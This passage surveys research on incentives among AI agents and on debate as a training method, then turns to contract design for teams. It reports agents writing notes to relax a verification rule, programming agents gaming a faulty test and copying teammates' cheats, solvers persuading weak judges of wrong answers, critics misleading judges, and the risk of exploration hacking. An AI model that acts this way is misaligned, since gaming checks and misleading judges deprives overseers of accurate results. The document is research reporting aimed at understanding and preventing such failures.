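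The models' parameters stay fixed during the game, and the agents learn through private notes carried from one episode to the next. An agent that follows the rules and rejects is usually told that its verdict was wrong. In Shi and colleagues' records, 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. In the same records, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without a log ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash across the ten models tested.

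An obvious repair is to penalise agents for accepting wrong answers. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, with an extra penalty *λ* for accepting a wrong answer. If the peer is right with probability *p*, accepting unchecked work earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*) on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 2*p*. Accepting is still better if

*λ* < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

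| How often the peer is right | Penalty needed to make rejecting as good |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty must grow as the agents become more reliable, so a fixed penalty will eventually be too small. Luo and colleagues instead reward the evidence behind a verdict. Without the log, an agent gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the answer is correct. With the log, it gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Rejecting unchecked work is then strictly dominant by the same margin at every value of *p*, and an agent that can get the log does better by using it. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because an earlier version without this reward made them worse at those tasks.

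They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes and tested it on ten new games of ten.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accepted without a log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without a log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

In a version of the game where messages could carry the log, the agents accepted 92% of the time once it had arrived, the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. A third of all verdicts in that version still accepted work without a complete log, down from 47.5%, but the researchers' check was strict, and some of these verdicts followed a full log in a slightly different format.

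A further test supports the view that the reward caused the rule-breaking. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always rejected. The untrained agent accepted without a log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference should have been larger if the untrained agent had been copying its partner or keeping its side of a bargain.

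The game's own scoring did not change, so a trained agent still loses points by following the rules. It was told more than three times as often as an untrained agent that its rejections were wrong, but it relaxed the rule in its notes less often. Further training on the game's own points would probably undo the improvement.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating in teams of programming agents through 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most experiments, the agents used the model gpt-5.6-luna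 and could open a record of their teammates' programs. The record often marked each program as accepted or rejected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept programs that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

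Seeing a teammate cheat had a larger effect.

| Comparison | Lower share that cheated | Higher share that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Record with only honest work, or with an accepted cheat | 4% | 94% |
| New problem, after an empty record or an accepted cheat | 32% | 70% |
| Network of 256 agents, without or with a cheating neighbour | 2% | 44% |

The effect varied between models. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. With gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

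The existence of several equilibria cannot explain these results. Whether the system accepted a program depended only on that program, so an agent's teammates had no effect on what its cheating would achieve. If acceptance counts as a reward, it favours cheating whatever the others do. The effect of the sentence about acceptance fits this explanation. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%, which also fits.

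But a constant reward cannot explain a rise from 4% to 94%, and 68% is still a high rate of copying for a cheat that an audit has overturned. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In the networks, the record marked no program as accepted, yet cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Imitation therefore seems to be the main cause of the spread, while the acceptance rule helps start it and makes agents more willing to copy.

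Agents that copy a cheat may be following a teammate's example or simply learning a trick that works. In one experiment, Vaid showed agents working alone a cheat with no author, and the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Saying that the cheat came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. These results suggest that knowing the trick matters more than who used it. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so cheating did not always carry over.

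Warnings from honest teammates helped most when the record had not marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted". To better separate imitation from the incentive to get work accepted, an experimenter could show agents a teammate's cheat and tell them that acceptance depends on hidden tests that the cheat would fail. Agents that still copied it would be imitating without any prospect of reward.

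## Debate games for training honest AI systems

Debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives two AI systems opposite rewards, whereas most of the agents in the last section shared a reward. One system answers a question and defends its answer, the other looks for flaws, and a judge who may know much less than either decides who won. Training rewards the winner. The method is meant for work that people can't check directly, in the hope that being right is the best way to win.

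*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for some input, and the first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which depends on an outside library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

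Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol (the rules of the debate) as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This standard is close to full implementation. It is easier to meet in debate because debate is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

### Why opposite rewards help

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected reward. The players can also each take a strategy from a different equilibrium and still be in equilibrium. To see why, let *u*(*A*, *B*) be the first player's reward, so that the second player gets −*u*(*A*, *B*), and suppose that (*A*₁, *B*₁) and (*A*₂, *B*₂) are both equilibria. Then

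*u*(*A*₁, *B*₁) ≥ *u*(*A*₂, *B*₁) ≥ *u*(*A*₂, *B*₂) ≥ *u*(*A*₁, *B*₂) ≥ *u*(*A*₁, *B*₁).

The first and third steps hold because the first player cannot gain by switching, and the second and fourth because the second player cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the terms are equal. *A*₁ therefore does as well against *B*₂ as the best reply, *A*₂, and *B*₂ does as well against *A*₁ as the best reply, *B*₁. So (*A*₁, *B*₂) is an equilibrium too.

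The two players in a zero-sum game don't have to agree on an equilibrium, and no equilibrium can be worse for both of them than another. The two workers with a bonus of 3, however, could end up both shirking, which was worse for both of them, because neither gained by starting to work alone.

Opposite rewards also help learners reach an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic result that when no-regret learners have opposite rewards, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. But in the first-price auction, no-regret bidders could keep prices far below the equilibrium level.

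These advantages come from the rewards, not from arguing itself. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Either can end the debate by refusing to take part. If one refuses, the other gains nothing by agreeing to debate, so mutual refusal is an equilibrium even when both care a great deal about the truth. At some intermediate levels of concern for the truth, caring more makes the pair less accurate. Each person then chooses at random among ways of arguing, and caring more leads them to choose the less helpful arguments more often.

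### What equal rewards leave open

Equilibria with equal rewards can involve very different behaviour. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning in a simple debate where the judge accepts any answer that the second debater fails to refute.

| | Second debater looks for a flaw | Second debater does not look |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | 100% | 100% |
| **False answer, flaw can be found** | 0% | 100% |
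| **False answer, flaw cannot be found** | 100% | 100% |

Without the third row, the first debater would tell the truth in every equilibrium, because the second would benefit from looking if there were any chance of a false answer. The third row adds equilibria in which the first debater lies. These have the same value as the honest ones, so the zero-sum structure doesn't exclude them.

Training could have trouble even without the third row. While the first debater is honest, the second earns nothing by looking for flaws, so it may stop looking. False answers then win as often as true ones until the second debater starts looking again.

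Arguments like those in the third row are a known problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments". Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims that the product of two huge primes is prime. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains an actual factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, so they know some range must contain a factor, but there is no published fast method for finding it. A second debater who has to pick a range to dispute, and then a narrower range within it, will almost certainly pick one with no factor.

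The result about no-regret learners is also limited, because it concerns average play. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If each player makes the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle through all four combinations. Each shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but their play never settles. A developer normally deploys the model from the end of training, which may be at any point in such a cycle.

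Training may also stop at a local equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by a small change. Suppose a debater wins 40% of the time by bluffing, 30% with a clumsy honest argument and 60% with a skilful honest one. Small steps from bluffing towards honesty lower its reward at first, so training may never reach the skilful argument. The proof above relies on comparing each strategy with all the alternatives, so it does not apply to local equilibria, and their values can differ. A local equilibrium is easier to escape than joint shirking, because one debater could find the improvement by searching more widely.

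### The claims in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They ask separately whether good play in debate means honest answers and whether training has produced good play. They use three claims to argue that it has.

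| Claim | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Two models of realistic size could reach an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little gain, and the outputs look roughly reasonable |
| This local equilibrium is approximately global | Partial evidence that training can find it, and tests for strategies the models avoided |

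Even if a proof shows that good models exist, training may not find them. A reward that has stopped rising is not enough evidence that it has, because the reward also stops rising at a bad local equilibrium.

The third claim has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues first need to show that training could find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time. They cite fast algorithms for Stackelberg games, where one player commits to a strategy and the other replies. But these algorithms are for games small enough to write out as a table, and a debate between language models is too large for that.

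They then argue that the main remaining danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a well-rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They call this judgement "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box empty. They also say they have no good evidence against a simpler failure, in which training gets stuck in a local minimum.

Finally, they need a way to rule out exploration hacking, and nobody has one yet. One of their suggestions is to freeze the first debater and keep training the second. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The test makes sense in a zero-sum game because a player using an equilibrium strategy gets at least its equilibrium reward against any opponent. But the test can miss exploration hacking if the second debater fails to find a strategy that exploits the first. One would also need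 to freeze the second debater and retrain the first.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that a developer could not yet make a strong case of this kind. Their outline also assumes a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol they had in mind was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025. It works as follows.

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
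2. The estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover gains if these show that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite.
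5. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgement settles the last subclaim.

The estimator can now express uncertainty about where the flaw is. Suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover can't identify the right range either, so it will probably choose an empty one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another split into ten, the error is about one point. Hiding the flaw therefore earns the prover very little reward.

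Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average reward in this game, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting and *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For every prover that is right on a share *c* of questions, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about *c*/*ρ*^(*d* + 1).

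The prover therefore answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where it commits first. To guarantee 95% accuracy, *ε* must be 1%. If *ρ* is 4 and there are five rounds, the prover can fail to solve its subclaims, or have an argument that is too sensitive, on at most about one question in 410,000. Training must also come so close to equilibrium that switching to a better strategy would raise a debater's reward by less than about 0.0000024, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

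The second result shows that each prover has a good estimator, which is weaker than showing that one estimator is good against all provers. In matching pennies, the player who moves second can always win, but no single move wins against both heads and tails. The proof gets the estimator's probabilities from a procedure that looks for ways a given prover could tell them from the truth, so the estimator may have to change when training changes the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

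The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it does not cover each one. The estimator becomes eight times larger with each extra subclaim per round, which limits the method to a few subclaims at a time. The 2025 version of the paper defined sensitivity incorrectly, which undermined the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are now co-authors.

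### Making honesty a dominant strategy

The same three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) state in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, Alice and Bob, in this protocol. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob may object that her answer depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he uses a set rule to pick a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. A human judges the last subclaim, and Alice loses if she was wrong about it.

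In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is in fact false, at most half the papers support it, so at least one sixth of all papers are ones she has misreported as supporting it. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she listed. His chance of picking a misreported paper is at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

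With 99 papers, Alice would list 66. At least 17 of those must be wrong for there to be no majority, so Bob's chance is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

If Alice instead lists 50 of the 99, a single error overturns her answer, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50. The protocol makes her lose for offering a fragile argument, even if all 50 papers support the claim. The method therefore cannot establish true claims that hold by only a narrow margin.

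The measure of fragility is the same *ρ* as in prover-estimator debate. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *δ* of being wrong, the overall answer has a probability of at most *ρδ* of changing. A two-thirds majority has a *ρ* of 4. An argument that needs all *q* of its steps to be right has a *ρ* of *q*, which is high for long mathematical proofs. The false claim about the prime needs all ten ranges to be empty, so its *ρ* is 10. If the limit is 4, Alice loses with that argument even though Bob cannot find the factor.

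When each subclaim needs its own argument, Bob must pick a wrong subclaim at every level. With *d* levels, his chance of catching a false answer in each debate is at least 1/*ρ^d*, so Li and colleagues repeat the debate until he is almost certain to succeed. The table shows how much work this takes if *ρ* is 4 and every claim has 99 subclaims.

| Levels | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance | Human judgements needed to check everything |
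|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | About 16 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | About 290 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | About 4,700 | About 9.5 billion |

Each debate takes only one human judgement, which greatly reduces the judging required, but the total number of judgements needed still quadruples with each level. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can only question the human judge and every step of the argument is at least this sensitive. With five levels, any such protocol that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 1,000 judgements.

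### Are dominant strategies easier to train?

Li and colleagues write that training for dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria, but they cite no experiment. The earlier regret bound for dominant actions gives some theoretical support, but it depends on the dominant action beating every alternative by a margin, which honesty does not do here.

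Honesty is weakly dominant for Alice because it always wins, though lying can sometimes do equally well. If Bob has fallen into the habit of always picking the first paper, Alice can misreport any of the others without risk. Bob's rule is only approximately weakly dominant, because it is close to the best possible against every Alice only when the debate is repeated often enough to catch nearly every lie. Against an honest Alice, he loses whatever he does, so he gets no reward for following the rule. Against an Alice who always misreports the same papers, he would do better in a single debate by picking one of them directly.

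A simple way round this may be to run Bob's rule as a fixed program and train only Alice. A designer could do this for something like a majority vote, because the rule requires no knowledge of the subject. Alice would then win every debate with a true answer she could defend and lose at least 1 in *ρ^d* with a false one. This is an ordinary single-agent learning problem in which defensible true answers win more often than false ones, but with five levels the difference in a single debate could be as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

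No published experiment seems to have trained the same models under both protocols. The closest evidence comes from a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The model played both a solver and a critic, and a weaker model with fixed parameters voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

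| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training continued. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

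The result depended on careful tuning. Kenton and colleagues trained both roles at once and cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable. They did not try updating the critic more often than the solver. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting objections to 150 words solved this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

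The judge's bias had changed the rewards so that long objections won whether or not they were right. The long-winded critic was therefore not stuck in a bad equilibrium of an otherwise sound game. A dominant strategy would not help, because Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the final human judgement is correct. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar study by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

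Debate may also fail to help a judge before any training begins. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to report the critic's objections without checking them.

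### Learning the answer through debate

The protocols above assume that an honest debater already knows the answers or can work them out. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that have to learn them from the judge's verdicts. In their simplest example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The Proposer gives an answer and one of two supporting arguments, and the Responder then endorses "yes" or "no". One of the arguments is sound, but the debaters don't know which. If the Proposer uses the sound argument, the judge announces the correct answer; otherwise, the judge announces whatever the Responder endorsed.

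The Proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it as long as it wins, and tries another when it loses. Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer. One time in four, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. It then wins every round, so it never switches to the right answer.

Such an absurd-sounding Responder meets a common standard of good play because it makes its worst-case loss as small as possible. In the worst case, the Proposer is right and uses the sound argument every time. The Responder then loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies are equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds that the Responder could have won. Under that rule, the Responder should always disagree, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

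A Responder that learned by trial and error would probably escape the bad outcome, since it would win as soon as it tried disagreeing. The main risk is that the Responder has stopped trying to disagree. This could happen if it has faced mostly honest answers, because its objections would rarely have been rewarded.

Lechner and colleagues also argue that debaters who cooperate to find the answer can sometimes learn in cases where opposing debaters fail. Their cooperating debaters act as a single learner, but two models trained separately on a shared reward would again face the coordination problem of the climbing game and lose the main advantage of a zero-sum game.

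Wrong verdicts harm learning more in debate than in ordinary training. Suppose the answer is always the same and a third of the feedback is wrong. A learner told the answer directly could go by the majority. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, debaters whose judge errs that often can do no better than guess, because even an accurate verdict sometimes reflects a bad exchange of arguments. If the judge makes no errors, the same debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average.

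### What honest debaters choose to say

Even if training succeeds and the judge reaches the right verdict every time, the debaters still choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that suggests poor maintenance was to blame, although nobody asked the judge to consider the cause.

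All these ways of winning earn the same reward, so a debater with even a slight interest in what else the judge comes to believe will choose among them on that basis. Holland and colleagues show that this can also happen in a protocol where a debater reports probabilities and the opponent may challenge any that are clearly wrong. Small distortions in one direction can pass unchallenged in each round and still convey a lot over a long debate. Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a pattern of distortion in one direction across many rounds. This requires more work from the judge and limits only this kind of distortion, so the debater can still choose which evidence about the bridge to present.

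## Payment rules that leave only the desired equilibrium

The designer of a debate can avoid some bad equilibria by giving the two sides opposite rewards. A firm that needs two people to work on the same project can't do that, but it can change how much it pays, whom it pays more, and what it tells them.

### What it costs to rule out joint shirking

In the two-worker example, the project always succeeds if both work. The firm then pays both bonuses every time, so its cost is their sum.

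| What the firm wants | First bonus | Second bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work is an equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Joint work is the only equilibrium | Just over 4 | Just over 2 | Just over 6 |
| Working is strictly dominant for both | Just over 4 | Just over 4 | Just over 8 |

In the second row, working is dominant for the first worker, and the second worker then gains by working too. The firm spends 2 more than in the first row to rule out joint shirking, and 2 less than if it made working dominant for both.

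Both the total bonus and how it is split affect what agents learn. If the firm offers 3 to each worker, replicator learners reach joint work from about 74% of starting points. If it offers just over 4 to one and just over 2 to the other, for almost the same total, they reach joint work from any starting point at which both work at least occasionally. They may take a long time, because these bonuses leave each worker with only a tiny gain from working. Bonuses of 4.4 and 2.4, the pair used earlier to bound shirking under iterated dominance, cost 6.8 and give clearer signals.

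### Why identical workers get unequal pay

Winter found that the cheapest scheme of this kind must give each of several identical workers a different bonus if and only if the project has increasing returns to effort. Returns are increasing when each additional worker who makes an effort raises the chance of success by more than the last one did.

Let *P*(*k*) be the probability of success when *k* of the *n* workers work, and let *c* be the cost of effort. The firm puts the workers in some order and offers the one in position *k* a bonus just above

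*c* / [*P*(*k*) − *P*(*k* − 1)].

Each worker gets a bonus that makes effort worthwhile if everyone earlier in the order works and everyone later shirks. The first worker therefore works whatever the others do, the second works because the first does, and so on down the list.

No cheaper set of public bonuses leaves only the desired equilibrium. To prevent an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, someone must gain by working alone, which takes a bonus of at least *c*/[*P*(1) − *P*(0)]. When only that person works, someone else must gain by joining in, which takes a bonus of at least *c*/[*P*(2) − *P*(1)]. Those already working never want to stop, because each new worker makes their effort more valuable. Repeating the argument for each remaining worker gives the whole list of bonuses.

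For a project that needs all *n* tasks done, the bonus is 2 for the last worker and doubles for each earlier worker, up to 2ⁿ for the first.

| Workers | Joint work is an equilibrium | Joint work is the only equilibrium | Working is dominant for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

A firm whose ten-person project is worth 500 can easily afford to meet the first standard but cannot meet the second with public bonuses.

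The problem disappears when efforts are substitutes. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a project succeeds with probability 0 if neither of two agents works, 0.5 if one does and 0.75 if both do. Effort costs 0.25. An agent adds less when the other is already working, so a bonus large enough to make effort worthwhile then is also large enough when the other is idle. A bonus of 1 each makes joint work an equilibrium, and anything above 1 makes working strictly dominant. (The project is worth only 1, so the firm does better to pay one agent 0.5 and leave the other out.) Dütting and colleagues look for the best contract among those that make the desired effort a pure equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one. This is harmless with substitutes, but with complements it can understate the cost of a reliable contract a hundredfold, as in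 the last row of the table.

### Divide and conquer

Winter's scheme is related to divide and conquer, an approach that Segal (2003) studied in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*. In Segal's setting, one party trades with several agents whose choices affect one another. A typical case is a platform that needs shops to join. The payments in this setting depend on what each agent visibly does, not on whether a joint project succeeds.

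*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) gives an example in which two agents decide whether to join a platform. Joining costs an agent 1 if the other also joins and 2 if it joins alone. If the platform pays each agent 1, both joining is an equilibrium, but so is neither joining. To leave only the first equilibrium, the platform pays one agent slightly more than 2 and the other slightly more than 1. The larger payment makes the first agent join whatever the other does, so the smaller payment is enough to make the second join too.

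When agents differ, the total the scheme must pay depends on the order in which it ranks them. Halac describes a firm that raises 3 units of capital from two investors, one with 1 unit and one with 2. The chance of success is proportional to the capital raised, and a safe investment returns 10%. If the firm puts the large investor first, it must promise that investor 15% on success and the small one 10%, for a total of 0.4. In the reverse order, the small investor would need 30%, because a project with 1 unit succeeds only a third of the time, and the total would be 0.5. Putting the large investor first gives that investor the higher rate but costs the firm less overall, because the large investor depends less on the other.

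A tiny difference in workers' effort costs can determine which of them is paid much more. If one worker's effort costs 0.99 and the other's costs 1, the cheapest public scheme pays the first about 3.96 and the second 2.

Larger differences can have the opposite effect. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023), in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, consider two workers who, if they shirk, still finish their tasks half and two thirds of the time, respectively. To make joint work an equilibrium, the firm would pay them 2 and 3. To make it the only equilibrium, the firm pays each 3, because the first worker, whose effort matters more, needs 3 to work even if the other shirks. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this might help explain equal bonuses in teams of unequal ability, such as the $371,233 that every player on the NBA's winning team received in the 2021–22 season. Their model fits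 the spread of ability among NBA players well. But a league could have many simpler reasons for splitting a prize equally, and the data do not show whether players would shirk under another split.

### Changing the tasks instead of the pay

A firm may also be able to change how effort turns into success. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination: A functional optimization approach*, describes two consultants who must produce an analysis and a report. The chance of success equals the completed share of whichever task is less complete. If one consultant does the analysis and the other the report, either one working alone achieves nothing, so joint shirking is an equilibrium however large the bonus for success. If each does half of both tasks, each one's work adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success whatever the other does. With an effort cost of 1, a bonus just over 2 then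 makes working strictly dominant for both.

Hatakeyama proves that the cheapest arrangement is for each of *n* workers to add 1/*n* to the chance of success and receive *n* times the cost of effort. This holds over a wide range of technologies in which the project always succeeds if everyone works. For ten workers, the total is 100. A firm that checked only the equilibrium condition would prefer the all-or-nothing project, which seems to cost 20, but using public bonuses to rule out joint shirking in that project costs 2,046.

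### Hiding who comes first

The public scheme costs 6 because the first worker knows that nobody has gone before. Halac and colleagues show that the firm can pay less by keeping the workers uncertain about their place in the order.

In a simple version, the firm secretly offers the first worker a bonus of just over 4 or just over 2, with equal probability. The second worker knows these odds but not the result. The first worker is sure to work for the higher bonus, so the second knows there is at least a 50% chance that the first will work. A bonus of just over 8/3, or about 2.67, is therefore enough to make the second work. Knowing this, the first works even for the lower bonus. The two bonuses cost the firm an average of about 3 + 2.67 = 5.67 in total.

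The firm can save more by making both workers uncertain. Suppose it draws a number from 1 to 100, gives it to one worker at random, and gives the next number up to the other. Each worker sees only their own number.

- A worker with number 1 gets just over 4 and works regardless.
- A worker with a number from 2 to 100 gets just over 2.67. There is a 50% chance that the partner has the number below.
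- A worker with number 101 gets just over 2, because the partner must have number 100.

A worker with number 1 works, so a worker with number 2 works, and so on. Both workers nearly always get 2.67, and the average total is about 5.34, approaching 5.33 as more numbers are used. Identical workers now get equal pay almost every time, so unequal pay comes from making the contracts public, not from requiring a unique equilibrium. The savings are much larger in bigger teams. By the same formula, ten workers cost about 100 instead of 2,046.

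Working also becomes risk-dominant at a bonus of 2.67, since both calculations assume a partner who works half the time. But the hidden scheme relies on up to 101 steps of reasoning, so it is poorly suited to trial-and-error learners. They would have to learn separately what to do with each number, and effort could spread upwards only from number 1, which comes up in one project in a hundred. Learners that noticed only the size of their bonus could get stuck shirking. If both shirk whenever the bonus is 2.67, a worker with that bonus has a partner who works about 0.5% of the time, so shirking remains the best reply.

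Secrecy raises problems among people too. Halac and colleagues find that if workers can show one another their contracts, the firm can no longer be sure of doing better than with public contracts. The firm must also be able to commit to its lottery. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, study the case where agents cannot see one another's offers. They find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if an agent who gets an unexpected offer still believes the others got the expected ones. In the two-worker example, a firm that cannot commit could secretly cut the first worker's bonus from 4 to 2, and the first worker would accept because they would still believe that the second will work.

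Halac and colleagues also examine a scheme where workers don't know their own bonus. Each independently has a 1% chance of being told they are "guaranteed" and will get just over 4. Anyone else gets just over 200 if their partner turns out to be guaranteed, and nothing otherwise. Guaranteed workers always work, and the others are paid only when paired with one, so they don't need to worry that their partner will shirk. The average cost is about 4.04, almost as low as with the equilibrium condition alone. However, a learner would get nothing from 99% of its projects and 200 from the rest, so it would need a great many projects to notice that effort pays.

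Yuan describes the choice as a trilemma between low cost, fairness and transparency, and proposes a scheme to resolve it in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (2025). Workers first choose between two public messages and then decide whether to work. Bonuses are equal and public, and the scheme costs no more than partial implementation. But it relies on removing weakly dominated strategies in rounds, and Cabrales showed that adaptive agents can drift away from the desired outcome in such schemes.

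### Could the agents simply agree to cooperate?

All these schemes guard against the worst equilibrium, which may seem too pessimistic. With a bonus of 2.2, each worker gets 1.20 if both work and 0.55 if both shirk. Two workers who can talk would presumably agree to work, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it. A firm that pays 6 would then waste 1.60.

Talking gives limited reassurance, however, because a worker who meant to shirk would make the same promise as an honest one. The shirker still wants the partner to work, since that raises the shirker's reward from 0.55 to 1.10. A worker who believes a false promise and works alone gets 0.10. At this bonus, a worker should keep the agreement only if at least 82% sure that the partner will. Old colleagues may well be that sure of each other, but strangers may not be. If pay depends on how the workers compare,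 as in Glover's example, talking helps them agree to shirk.

How much the firm should pay depends on which equilibrium it expects. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, accepts that contracts built for the worst case can forgo large profits when agents coordinate well, but proves that divide-and-conquer offers are optimal for any expectation at least as pessimistic as potential maximisation. In games with two agents and two actions, potential maximisation means expecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the joining example, the platform could pay each agent just over 1.5 to make joining risk-dominant, or pay one agent 2 and the other 1 to make it the only equilibrium. Both cost about 3, so a platform that expects the risk-dominant outcome can have certainty at no extra cost. Only a more optimistic platform would save money by paying 1 each.

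Chan's theorem applies to payments for each agent's own visible action. With bonuses for team success, making work certain costs 6 under public contracts, while making it risk-dominant costs just over 5.33. *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, a paper on subsidies under uncertainty, also supports more moderate payments. When agents are uncertain about payoffs, the subsidies that leave only one equilibrium are equal for identical agents and do not make the desired action strictly dominant for any agent. This result depends on how agents reason about what others know.

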